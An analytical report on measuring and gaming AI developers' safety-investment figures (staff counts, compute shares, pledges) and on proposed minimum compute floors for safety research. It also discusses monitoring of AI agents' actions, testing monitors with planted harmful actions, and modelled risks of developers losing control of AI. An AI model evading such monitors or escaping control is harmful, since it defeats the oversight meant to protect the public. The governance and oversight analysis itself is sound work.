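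David Robinson resigned the same month. He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. OpenAI could restore its headcount by hiring one graduate, who would know much less about what had gone wrong in those launches.

### When one appointment matters more than fifty

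A hiring announcement is stronger evidence about safety when the new hire has authority that nobody at the company had before. Suppose a developer's safety team finds a serious flaw in a dangerous model before release 60% of the time, and managers delay the release in 30% of those cases. The company then delays 18% of its dangerous releases. Hiring fifty more researchers might raise the detection rate to 80%, and the share of dangerous releases delayed to 24%. Hiring one official who delays the release after 90% of the existing team's warnings would raise that share to 54%.

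The result changes if the team detects few dangerous releases. With a detection rate of 10%, the same official would stop only 9% of them. Adding fifty researchers who raised the rate to 60% would stop 18%, even if managers still ignored most warnings. These percentages are invented to illustrate why a reader needs to know both what staff and what authority come with an appointment.

An official's formal authority is worth less if the chief executive can dismiss anyone who uses it. Evidence of real authority could include a fixed term, a right to take objections directly to the board, or a past case in which the official held back a product the company wanted to sell. A single delayed release would be weak evidence, since the model may have been unfinished.

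Some appointments with oversight duties would not appear in a staff count. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026 and became a member of its Safety and Security Committee. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes the committee's role as overseeing how OpenAI manages risk. Because a board member is not an employee, his appointment does not add to the safety headcount, but he could have more influence on a release than many of the people included in it.

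Christiano's reputation might also lead outsiders to trust OpenAI more before he has changed anything. He tried to prevent this by writing that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### Details that would make an announcement checkable

A developer could make a hiring announcement much more useful by publishing a few other facts about the team. For the invented team of 40, they might look like this:

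| | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| People on the team | 40 | 37 |
| Full-time equivalents | 38 | 31 |
| Median time on the team | 30 months | 14 months |
| Team leader reports to | Chief executive | Head of product |

The net change in headcount corrects the impression that 15 hires made the team larger. The company should also list hires, departures and transfers separately, because a team that stays at 40 people may have kept everyone or replaced half its members.

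Counting full-time equivalents shows a further loss. At the end of the year, 12 of the 37 people spend half their time on product work, so the team has the equivalent of 31 full-time researchers. This number is easier to dispute than a list of names because managers have to estimate how people divide their hours.

The median time on the team falls by more than half because many experienced people left. A team that doubles through hiring can also have a low median, so readers would need to compare the median with the number of departures to tell whether it is a bad sign.

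The reporting line shows who can overrule the team. In this example, it is a warning sign that the team's leader now reports to the head of product instead of the chief executive, though a capable head of product might listen more carefully than a distracted chief executive. OpenAI disclosed part of its reporting line in August 2026, when its spokesperson identified Jain, but it gave no staff numbers.

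A developer could publish all of this without naming junior researchers or describing their projects, but outsiders would still depend on the company for accurate numbers. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began letting assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside it in November 2026. Their announced task is to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which doesn't include counting staff. But the arrangements allow them to talk with employees, who would know which colleagues had left and which had only changed titles.

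## Reporting rules that leave less room for gaming

If developers had to report a safety team's departures as well as its hires, readers could work out whether the team grew. Similar rules would deal with most of the other weaknesses in safety investment metrics. None needs new technology, and companies already follow versions of several when they report their debts or research spending. But each rule prevents only one way of making a figure look better, and a determined developer can look for others.

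### A written definition with exclusions

A developer should write down what it counts as safety work before it calculates the figure. The exclusions matter more than the description, because a phrase like "work that makes our models safer" rules out almost nothing. A better definition would be "research on preventing catastrophic harm from our models, excluding content moderation, fraud prevention, customer privacy and service reliability". Under this definition, the imaginary company with 50 safety researchers could not have reported 300 safety staff.

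Government statisticians faced a similar problem with research in general. In June 1963, national experts met at a villa in Frascati, Italy, to agree on how to measure research and development. Their agreement became the OECD's *Frascati Manual*, which is now in its seventh edition. That edition, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), counts an activity as R&D only if it meets all five of these criteria:

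- Novel: it aims at findings that are new to the business and not already in use in the industry.
- Creative: it pursues original ideas that improve on existing knowledge, which rules out routine changes.
- Uncertain: nobody can say precisely at the start what it will find, or how much time and money it will take.
- Systematic: someone has planned and budgeted for it, and keeps records of the process and the outcome.
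- Transferable or reproducible: other researchers could use or repeat the results, even if the company keeps them secret from outsiders.

The manual does not discuss AI safety, but its rules on tests, troubleshooting and software suggest how to sort five borderline activities:

| Activity | Deciding criterion | Does it count as research? |
|---|---|---|
| Running an established test for weapons knowledge on each new model | Creative | No, even if researchers run the test |
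| Repeating a competitor's published interpretability experiment | Novel | Only if the project looks into a possible discrepancy |
| Blocking a newly discovered jailbreak | Uncertain | No if a small change to a filter is enough, yes if the fix needs new research |
| Reading a model's transcripts for signs of deception | Systematic, transferable | Only with a plan, a budget and written results |
| Inventing a new way to encrypt model weights | All five | Yes |

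The manual also has a useful rule that only the extra cost of the experiment counts as R&D when a project is partly experimental. This applies to the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, for example, because it produces electricity as well as knowledge. By the same rule, a developer that uses 40 units of compute to monitor its models and 3 more to try out a new detector would count only the 3 units.

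The manual settles some hard cases by convention because they have no right answer. It counts the first three phases of a drug trial as R&D, but counts the fourth, which follows approval, only if it brings a further scientific advance. The convention may misclassify some trials, but everyone misclassifies them in the same way, so the totals remain comparable. Anthropic's decision to count evenly balanced projects as capabilities work could serve the same purpose if other developers adopted it.

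The five criteria separate research from routine work, but they don't distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Training a larger model could easily satisfy all five, so a safety definition also needs to test what the research is for. The criteria also exclude some work that protects people, such as routine testing for weapons knowledge. They have long been used mainly to compile statistics, where a company gains little by exaggerating. By contrast, the Chinese firms that stood to gain a tax cut relabelled ordinary costs as R&D even though they had to pass an audit.

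### A narrow figure, a broad figure and a fixed total

Publishing two figures side by side would settle much of the argument about whether safety is everyone's job. The narrow figure would cover research on catastrophic risks, and the broad one would add monitoring, security and research that serves safety and capabilities equally. A developer could take credit for the wider work without passing it off as research on catastrophic risks. If only the broad figure rose, readers would know to ask what the developer had added to it.

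The weakness of this rule is that other people may quote only one of the two figures. Developers would naturally put the broad figure in the headline, and a reporter might merge the two into a range, as Ghaffary did with Anthropic's two shares. Descriptive names would help, because "safety research" and "safety research, monitoring and security" are harder to confuse than two percentages both labeled "safety".

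The developer should report both figures as shares of the same total and define that total the same way every year, so that it can't report a share of all compute one year and a share of research compute the next. If it also publishes the absolute amounts, readers can calculate whichever share they prefer.

A fixed total also has to be measured in some unit. Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep a database of all its compute in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip). Each entry would include the type of work and the type of chip. They would weight the hours by chip type because chips differ greatly in power. For example, if a developer's safety team gets 10 of every 100 GPU-hours, but on old chips a third as powerful as the others, it has 10% of the hours but only 3.6% of the computing power.

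A developer could also shrink its compute total by moving its large training runs to a sister company. A reporting rule could address this by adding up the compute of every company under common control. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, already combines revenue this way to determine whether a developer is large.

### Whole years and restated years

Reporting an average over a full year removes the gain from picking a quiet week, much as daily averages remove the gain for banks that shrink their balance sheets at the end of a quarter. But an annual average can hide a shortage. A safety team that got no chips for the three months before a major release, and plenty afterwards, could have the same average as a team with a steady supply, yet it could not have finished its experiments in time to affect the release. Publishing the figure for the lowest quarter next to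 the average would reveal the shortage.

When a developer changes its definition of safety investment, it should recalculate earlier years under the new definition and keep the old figures visible. Otherwise a wider definition looks like growth. SB 53 has a similar rule for the safety frameworks it requires. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

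Restating old figures does not help when staff apply an unchanged definition more generously. Managers who know that executives want a higher safety share may start counting borderline projects as safety work. An auditor could check for this by having the same people classify a sample of old and new projects without telling them the dates.

### Payments next to pledges

A developer that announces a pledge should report every year how much it has promised, put under contract and paid, and by when it will pay the rest. Companies already do something like this for their largest obligations. Anthropic's amended prospectus listed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, of which $69.8 billion, or less than 8%, was due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).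 If OpenAI had published such a table for its safety pledges, its Superalignment team would have known how much compute to expect and when.

The rule should also specify when a payment counts. Under accrual accounting, as the OECD defines it, a company records a cost when it uses the resource, regardless of when it pays. Suppose a developer buys $12 million of cloud credits in December for university researchers, who use them the following year. Cash accounting records the whole sum in the first year, while accrual accounting records it in the second. Neither method shows whether the researchers did anything useful with the credits.

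The corresponding rule for staff is to publish the net change in headcount alongside the number of hires. This stops a developer from presenting recruitment as growth, but the figures can still miss a loss of experience.

### The same developer, described twice

An invented developer had the following year. Its compute grew from 400 units to 1,000, and its workforce from 2,000 to 3,000. In 2025 it had reported a safety share of 7.5%, which covered safety research and mixed research. It now wants to include monitoring too. In a flattering disclosure for 2026, it writes:

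- Safety work's share of our compute rose from 7.5% to 10% (this year's figure includes monitoring).
- In one week in November, safety work used 20% of our research and monitoring compute.
- More than 400 of our people work on safety.
- We hired 30 safety researchers.
- We have committed $50 million to independent safety research.

Every statement is accurate. Under the reporting rules, the same records produce this page:

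| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute, including idle chips | 400 units | 1,000 units |
| Compute for research and training | 240 units | 600 units |
| Safety research (narrow figure) | 14 units, 3.5% of all compute | 24 units, 2.4% |
| Research serving safety and capabilities equally | 16 units, 4.0% | 36 units, 3.6% |
| Monitoring and filters | 14 units, 3.5% | 40 units, 4.0% |
| Broad figure (previous three rows) | 44 units, 11.0% | 100 units, 10.0% |
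| Safety researchers at end of year | 100, 5.0% of staff | 98, 3.3% |
| Hired or transferred in | 28 | 35 |
| Left or transferred out | 16 | 37 |
| All safety, security, and trust and safety staff | 290, 14.5% | 418, 13.9% |
| Outside research: pledged by 2030 | None | $50 million |
| Outside research: under contract | None | $12 million |
| Outside research: paid so far | None | $4 million |

*The company previously reported 7.5% for 2025. The broad figure for that year is now 11.0% because it includes monitoring.*

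The rise from 7.5% to 10% becomes a fall from 11% to 10% once both years use the same definition. The annual figures average out the 20% week, which came during a gap between training runs. Research used 9.2 units that week instead of the usual 11.5 or so, and the developer divided 2 units of broadly defined safety work by the total for research and monitoring. The team that hired 30 people shrank by two overall, and the developer has paid 8% of its pledge.

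The second page also includes good news that the first leaves out. Safety researchers used 24 units of compute, up 71% from 14, although compute use across the company grew faster. Readers can decide whether the amount or the share matters more.

The developer could still cheat. If it reclassified 10 units of mixed research as safety research, the narrow figure for 2026 would be 3.4%, almost the same as the year before. But the mixed row would drop from 36 units to 26, and a careful reader might ask why. Moving the 10 units from ordinary capabilities research instead would be much harder to notice, because that row has 540 units.

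### When a false figure breaks the law

These rules are voluntary, and a developer could publish the second page with invented numbers. Any penalty would depend on laws written for other purposes.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

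The law does not mention safety budgets, headcounts or compute shares, and it does not require anyone to publish them. A false figure might still fall under the ban if it described how the developer manages catastrophic risk. A false claim such as "We use 10% of our compute for research on preventing loss of control" seems to qualify. A general claim about "safety" that mostly covers fraud and moderation fits the wording less easily. No court appears to have decided either question.

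A developer could write a minimum safety share into the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must follow their own frameworks and may not lie about doing so. Reporting a false share would then be a false statement about compliance, and falling below the minimum would also be a violation. But the developer could later lower the minimum by publishing a revised framework and explaining the change.

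The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. Anthropic, which supported the bill, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The law's whistleblower provisions may be a stronger deterrent. They protect employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Those employees may not include the person who compiles the compute figures, but the law leaves other workers' existing rights to report violations intact.

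False statements can be much more expensive under securities law. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, becoming the first publicly traded developer of frontier AI, and OpenAI is reportedly considering a listing in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a false statement of a material fact in its registration documents, or an omission that made them misleading, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For a false statement elsewhere, such as in a blog post, investors generally have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless.

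A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A developer caught publishing a false figure for the share of its compute spent on safety could argue that investors care about revenue, not about a few percent of compute. Anthropic would have trouble making that argument, because nearly a third of its 335-page prospectus describes risks, including dangers from its own models, according to CBS News. But the law compensates investors who lose money, and a false safety figure could endanger the public without affecting the stock price.

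### The cases against AI washing

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has already punished firms for exaggerating their use of AI, which it calls "AI washing". In March 2024, it announced settlements with two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). Delphia had claimed for several years that its AI learned from clients' data to pick investments, but it did not have the capabilities it described. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's head of enforcement warned public companies to be careful about similar claims.

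In October 2024, Rimar Capital, its owner and a board member agreed to pay $310,000 over false claims about AI trading. Rimar had raised $3.725 million from 45 investors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Settles Charges for Defrauding Investors in “AI Washing” Scheme*. Rimar was small and raised this money privately, so a developer is not exempt from these rules just because its shares are not listed.

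None of the three cases concerned a safety figure, and all involved claims the regulator could call plainly false. A lawyer quoted in InvestmentNews' *Another AI-washing case shows where SEC is headed* (2024) described the allegations so far as "black-and-white" and thought the regulator might move on to less clear-cut ones. Allegations about flattering safety figures would be of this less clear-cut kind.

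### False, misleading and merely flattering

The invented developer's claims show how wide that area is. If its logs showed that all safety work used 6% of its compute and it reported 10%, the figure would be false. If it reported the rise from 7.5% to 10% without mentioning the new definition, both numbers would be right but the comparison would mislead. SB 53 and securities law forbid misleading statements as well as false ones, so the developer could be in trouble for that too. If it added the note about monitoring in brackets, it would probably be safe, even though many readers would skip the note. The claim about the week in November is safer still, because the developer said it covered one week.

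Cautious wording offers further protection. In its prospectus, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*, Anthropic warns that AI-driven research "may cause" its models' capabilities to advance faster than its safety measures. It also says it has a limited ability to measure how fast those capabilities are advancing. This may be an honest description of what Anthropic knows, but it would also be very hard to prove wrong.

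Reporting rules make gaming harder by giving a court a standard to check published figures against. If a developer has promised to publish annual averages under a written definition, presenting the figure from its best week under the same heading would be a false statement. Its lawyers would also have more trouble arguing that the error was reasonable. But a precise promise creates legal risk, so a cautious company may prefer a vague definition or none at all.

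### The penalty for disclosing first

A developer that publishes a low figure can look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. Someone who hears that Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety and vaguely remembers that OpenAI promised 20% may conclude that OpenAI does more, although the two percentages measure different things.

The ban on misleading statements may add to the problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exemption and the duty to publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments weaken this argument. But a developer can still say nothing about its safety share without legal risk under SB 53.

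Economic theory is more optimistic. It suggests that a developer can't hide a low safety share for long by staying silent if readers draw inferences from that silence. Suppose three developers have safety shares of 3%, 6% and 12%. Readers who see no figures assume each has the average, 7%, so the developer with 12% gains by publishing. Readers then expect the other two to average 4.5%, so the developer with 6% also gains by publishing. Only the developer with 3% stays silent, and readers can infer that its share is low.

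The argument depends on readers trusting the figures, knowing that they all follow one definition, and treating a developer's decision not to publish as bad news. None of these conditions holds for AI developers today. A competitor with a true share of 3% could choose a broad definition and announce 12%, which would make Anthropic's narrower figure look poor. Common rules would make the figures more consistent and would also make not publishing a figure more suspicious.

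Publishing at the same time would also spread the risk. Fist and colleagues want employees to push for more open sharing of information about AI research, including through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and would reserve legal mandates for subjects like risk management and incidents. Developers could agree through such a body to release their safety shares on the same day and in the same format, or a law could require it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes testing and transparency duties for companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI R&D. A law on reporting safety shares could apply to the same companies. Graders can give a missing figure the lowest score without waiting for an industry agreement or a law.

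There is little evidence on the size of the penalty for going first. Anthropic's stock opened 34% above its offer price two months after the company published its safety share, so investors were evidently not scared off, but they were also weighing revenue and much else. Other large developers have not published theirs, which is consistent with a penalty, but they could have many other reasons.

### Pairing spending with results

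A company can raise even an honest figure on resources by spending more, including on waste, so readers also need some evidence of what the work achieved. Safety benchmarks are one candidate, but scores on many of them rise with a model's general capability.

Anthropic already publishes one kind of evidence on results, including how much of its AI agents' activity it monitors, how long reviews take and how often it flags an agent's behaviour, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Soni reported that in August 2026 Anthropic's systems blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by agents, or at least 21,000 decisions. A rate this low could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. A developer could also lower the rate by changing how it counts. If it recorded each action as ten smaller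 steps, the same 21,000 blocks would become one in 470,000.

Outside evaluators could get better evidence by planting 200 harmful actions in an agent's ordinary work and counting how many the monitor stops. If it stops 150 one year and 150 the next, while spending on monitoring doubles, the extra money has not improved detection of those actions. The evaluators would also have to count false alarms, because a monitor that blocked everything would score 200. They would have to change the planted actions regularly, or the developer could tune its monitor to recognise the old ones.

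Rewarding a low count of incidents would encourage companies to stop looking for them, because a company that looks harder will usually find more. According to Soni, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and it released six at once. If a later batch contained only two, OpenAI's models might have improved, or its staff might have stopped looking.

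A developer could instead list its safety findings and what it changed because of them, such as retraining a model or delaying its release. This is closer to what outsiders care about, but it would also tempt the developer to record many trivial, easily fixed flaws, or to credit safety researchers with a delay that happened because the product wasn't ready.

Independent reviewers could judge which findings mattered. Anthropic's policy proposal would have developers publish regular reports on their overall risk and engage at least one outside evaluator to publish a review of those reports. A developer might then look for a lenient evaluator or withhold the most revealing records. The proposal would also have governments and industry set standards for evaluators and ensure they have enough funding and access to the models, which would make both tactics harder.

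Results should be assessed over several years, because good research often fails. The Frascati Manual counts a project that disproves its hypothesis as R&D like any other. In safety research, such a result can be valuable if it stops others from relying on a method that doesn't work. A developer under pressure to show annual results would have reason to drop the projects most likely to fail. It could move researchers from the unsolved problem of detecting a deceptive model to fine-tuning a monitor that already works, and both its spending and its results would look better.

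## Minimum compute shares for safety research

A safety compute floor would give developers a much stronger motive to game their safety share than reputation or a grade does. Falling below the floor would break the rule, and meeting it honestly might mean taking chips away from customers or capabilities research. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so relabelling one percentage point of compute as safety research would save a company of that size almost $100 million a quarter. Developers would also have reason to stop just above the minimum, as Chinese firms did at the thresholds for their tax cut.

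Researchers published detailed proposals for such a floor in the second half of 2026.

### A quarter of all compute

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to "pace" AI development, or delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which gave four options for doing this within the United States. The group had put the options together in less than a week and called them tentative.

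One option would require each developer to use at least, say, 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. A developer could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside non-profits.

These are shares of all compute, whereas Anthropic's 6% was a share of its AI R&D compute. If customers got exactly 70%, safety research would receive 25 of the remaining 30 percentage points, or 83% of R&D compute. A developer in Anthropic's position would have to raise safety's share of R&D compute about fourteenfold.

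With so little compute left for capabilities research, a developer could double its capabilities work by mislabelling another 5% of its compute as safety research. The AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that even honest safety research, using 25% of compute, would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% used for capabilities research.

### Publication as a substitute for classification

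A regulator enforcing a floor would normally have to decide which projects are safety research, and much research serves both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project wants to avoid that decision by having auditors check whether the developer has published the work, on the theory that a company has little reason to publish research worth keeping secret. A developer that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group credits the idea to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic.

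Suppose an experiment uses $10 million of compute and finds a training method worth $30 million to the company as a secret, but only $4 million once competitors can copy it. The company would not normally spend $10 million to get a method worth $4 million. But the floor requires it to spend that $10 million on published research anyway, so it is choosing between the training method and a published safety experiment. If the safety experiment is worth only $2 million to the company, the training method is still the better deal.

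Publication therefore reduces the temptation but doesn't always remove it. It works best when companies care mainly about their lead over competitors, because a shared discovery adds nothing to that lead, and less well when a company can use its own discovery sooner or better than others can. Publication also lets outsiders see what the company did, so a flagrant case could embarrass it even if the research was profitable.

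Under the rule, a developer would by default publish the results of every job it ran on safety compute, and all the code except categories approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's internal design. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more in a particular case. The auditors would have full access to the records, with instructions to make sure that any progress on capabilities was made public.

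The AI Futures Project would start the minimum share at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if developers effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the publication rules until they seemed to produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress, and then raise the minimum to about 25%.

The group admits that publication could make safety research less relevant. A company would not want to use its newest production code in an experiment if publication would leak it, so its researchers might study an older or simpler system. If they found a reliable way to detect deception in that system, it might not work on the model the company is about to release, even though the experiment would count in full towards the floor.

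Exceptions to a publication requirement make the research more relevant but let the company hide a capability gain. They could also be necessary for safety, since attackers can study a published defence. Leaks affect more than the companies, because foreign developers can read whatever American ones publish. The group asks for publication of only safety research under a purely American rule, but is more willing to require publication of all AI research under an international agreement.

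It also describes another version that it considers competitive with its own. The research would stay inside the company, and outside auditors would verify that it was safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights from the research in its best models, and the government would adjust the floor based on those gains. If the government followed the same reasoning as for the 5% starting point, it would keep the floor low while the gains were large.

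If unpublished research could count toward the minimum, researchers could work on the newest models without giving away trade secrets. But auditors would have to judge how valuable the research was to the company, which a publication requirement was supposed to make unnecessary, and the company would know much more about the research than they did. Auditors could check publication by comparing a list of jobs with a list of released files. To estimate the value of an unused training method, they would need experts who could predict what the company could do with it.

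### Logging and sampling

Under either version, someone has to measure all the developer's compute. Dean and Larsen offer the most detailed plan for this, but for a different rule, a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. In their hypothetical example, research with minimal effects on capabilities rises from 4% of compute to 11%, but the cap would not require this increase, because a developer could comply by devoting all the freed chips to customers.

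The compute database that Dean and Larsen propose would record each job's type of work and type of chip. For a research job, it would also record the owner, time, code and datasets, with links to the agent that started the job and to any other jobs or agents that the job started. An agent helping a safety researcher might launch a training run, and without these links an auditor could not trace the run back to the original project.

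For customer use, the database would record the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of that text was later used for training. The company would keep the transcript except on services where it stores no customer data. Each monitoring job would link to the work it monitored.

The company would convert its chip hours into a common unit and publish the conversion ratios so that outsiders could check whether it had overrated the chips it gave to its safety researchers. It would also estimate idle compute, including spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. Idle chips should not count toward a minimum safety share just because a safety team controls them.

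AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs, counting work as capabilities research if it had any positive effect on capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider perfect classification infeasible, and they too would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. This caution makes sense for a cap on capabilities research, but under a 25% floor for safety research it would stop much useful safety research from counting.

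Each report, perhaps one every two weeks, would include the method, likely mistakes, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 projects drawn at random from those the company had classified as having no significant effect on capabilities. A project's chance of being drawn would be proportional to the compute it used.

Suppose mislabelled capabilities work accounts for 10% of the compute from which the sample is drawn. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 draws lands on such work is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If it accounts for 2% of the compute, the chance is 45%. Splitting a mislabelled project into smaller ones would not lower these odds, because the pieces together would use the same compute.

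Readers may not recognise a mislabelled project when they find one. If they could identify it from its description only one time in five, the 96% would also fall to about 45%. Frequent reports would give them more chances, but not in proportion to the number of reports, because many of the same projects would reappear with similar descriptions.

Outside auditors would verify each report. According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, they must confirm both that the compute they can see is going where the company claims and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. If they see 100 units, of which 25 go to safety research, the company appears to meet a 25% floor. If it also uses 20 hidden units for capabilities research, its true safety share is less than 21%.

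*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to rely less on the company's own account. Devices attached to the network would capture evidence of what ran on the chips. The company would keep the evidence but give the verifier a signed code calculated from it. If anyone altered the evidence, the code would no longer match. The verifier could later demand a random sample of the evidence, and the company would enter it into a secure system that revealed only the information both sides had agreed on. For rules within one country, the AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough.

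### How large is a 6% error?

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because companies would then be under strong pressure to defeat it. They worry especially about computing done outside the company's own systems and about capabilities work classified as something else. Either can happen without deliberate lying, as staff under pressure interpret doubtful cases in the company's favour. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could conspire without the executives' knowledge.

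As safeguards, companies would state that they have not used outside compute or misclassified work in these ways, and would report through a channel with legal penalties. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated law as soon as possible. They expect legal liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully.

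They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. In the summary where they give this number, they do not say what the 6% is a share of, which matters greatly for a safety floor. The table applies three possible meanings to two cases. In their example without a slowdown, capabilities work takes 66% of all compute and other R&D takes 4%. In the AI Futures Project's proposal, capabilities research gets 5% and safety gets 25%.

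| Meaning of the 6% | Possible error when safety research gets 4% | Possible error when safety research gets 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of all compute | 6 points | 6 points |
| 6% of capabilities compute | 4.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 6% of safety compute | 0.2 points | 1.5 points |

If the 6% refers to all compute, the possible error is larger than the 4% share, so a company could report 4% while doing no safety research. Under the second meaning, the possible error is about as large as the share. Readers could rely on the reported 4% only under the third meaning.

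Under the first meaning, a company with a true share of 19% could report full compliance with a 25% floor. The reported safety share would still be roughly right, but if the missing 6 points went to capabilities research, that research would get 11% of compute instead of 5%. A system could therefore be accurate enough to show that safety research had grown a lot and still miss a doubling of capabilities research.

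The 6% is also an estimate for a system that no company has yet made a determined effort to game. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

A floor also raises the question of which other use should give up the compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, economist Gan (2026) studies a developer that begins with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months, and at full speed the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

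Gan assumes that the developer has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI during those months if it makes no changes. This number is a judgment taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. He also tests a starting risk of 25%. Like the example, his main case counts no danger after this period of development ends. Including some continuing danger barely changes his answer about where the compute should come from.

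Safety research produces knowledge that lowers all later risk. Half of the initial learning needs no dedicated compute, because the developer also learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If s is that share in percent, the rate of learning relative to the start is

½ + ½√(s/5).

Raising the share from 5% to 10% increases the rate by about 21%, and raising it to 25% increases the rate by 62%. Gan assumed this formula and set its overall strength so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

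A regulator in the model seeks the lowest risk without reducing customers' service over the 18 months by more than 11.5% or delaying any level of capability by more than a year. If the safety share is constant and comes only from customers' compute, it can rise to 14.8%, and the customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. Shifting more of the safety compute to the early months makes better use of the same budget, because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger. With that timing, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the case with less initial danger.

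Taking compute from capabilities research delays dangerous models and gives safety researchers more time. But it also makes development take longer, and some of the danger grows with time. At the constant share of 14.8%, a unit of safety compute taken from capabilities research reduces the danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers. However, taking it from capabilities research can be worse for customers, because they have to wait longer for better models and for the compute that this research will free when it ends.

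Taking safety compute from customers would remove more danger per unit of lost service if customers could use all of that freed compute, but taking it from capabilities research would remove more if they could use none of it. The two are equal when customers end up with 63.5% of all compute after the 18 months.

This result depends on the starting shares. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. When capabilities research has such a large share, a cut delays it less, and the company loses less by taking compute from it than from customers, even if customers could use all the compute the cut frees. The AI Futures Project's minimum for safety research would also take most of its compute from capabilities research, though the group chose its percentages for other reasons.

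Gan also considers a regulator that fixes the shares before it knows how well safety research works. Among the rules he tested, committing early loses little compared with waiting, unless safety work also advances capabilities. In that case, a regulator that waited would also learn how much it really gives up under each allocation, and might find that a different one was feasible.

Much real safety research does advance capabilities, so the exception is important. It supports starting with a low floor and adjusting it, as the AI Futures Project proposes. Publishing the research would not remove the problem, because competitors could use any published capability gains. But Gan's finding that safety compute is most useful early is a reason not to stay at 5% for long. A pilot before AI can fully automate coding would ease this conflict by giving the government time to test the rules and raise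 the floor before the most dangerous period.

The model cannot show how well a floor would withstand gaming, because Gan assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce every allocation and that the developer has no aims of its own. By his formula, a true safety share of 15% raises the rate of learning by 37%. If a third of that share were relabelled work with no safety value, the increase would be only 21%, and a regulator that trusted the reported share would expect much more protection than it got.

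### Whether compute is the right thing to require

Some safety research depends more on people than on chips, so a fixed share of compute could give researchers more than they need. Suppose a developer's compute quadruples in a year while its safety staff grows from 100 to 150. Under a constant 25% floor, each researcher would have about 2.7 times as much compute as before. Some would use it well, but others might repeat experiments or make them needlessly large. The developer would meet the floor either way. A publication rule would only help outsiders notice the waste.

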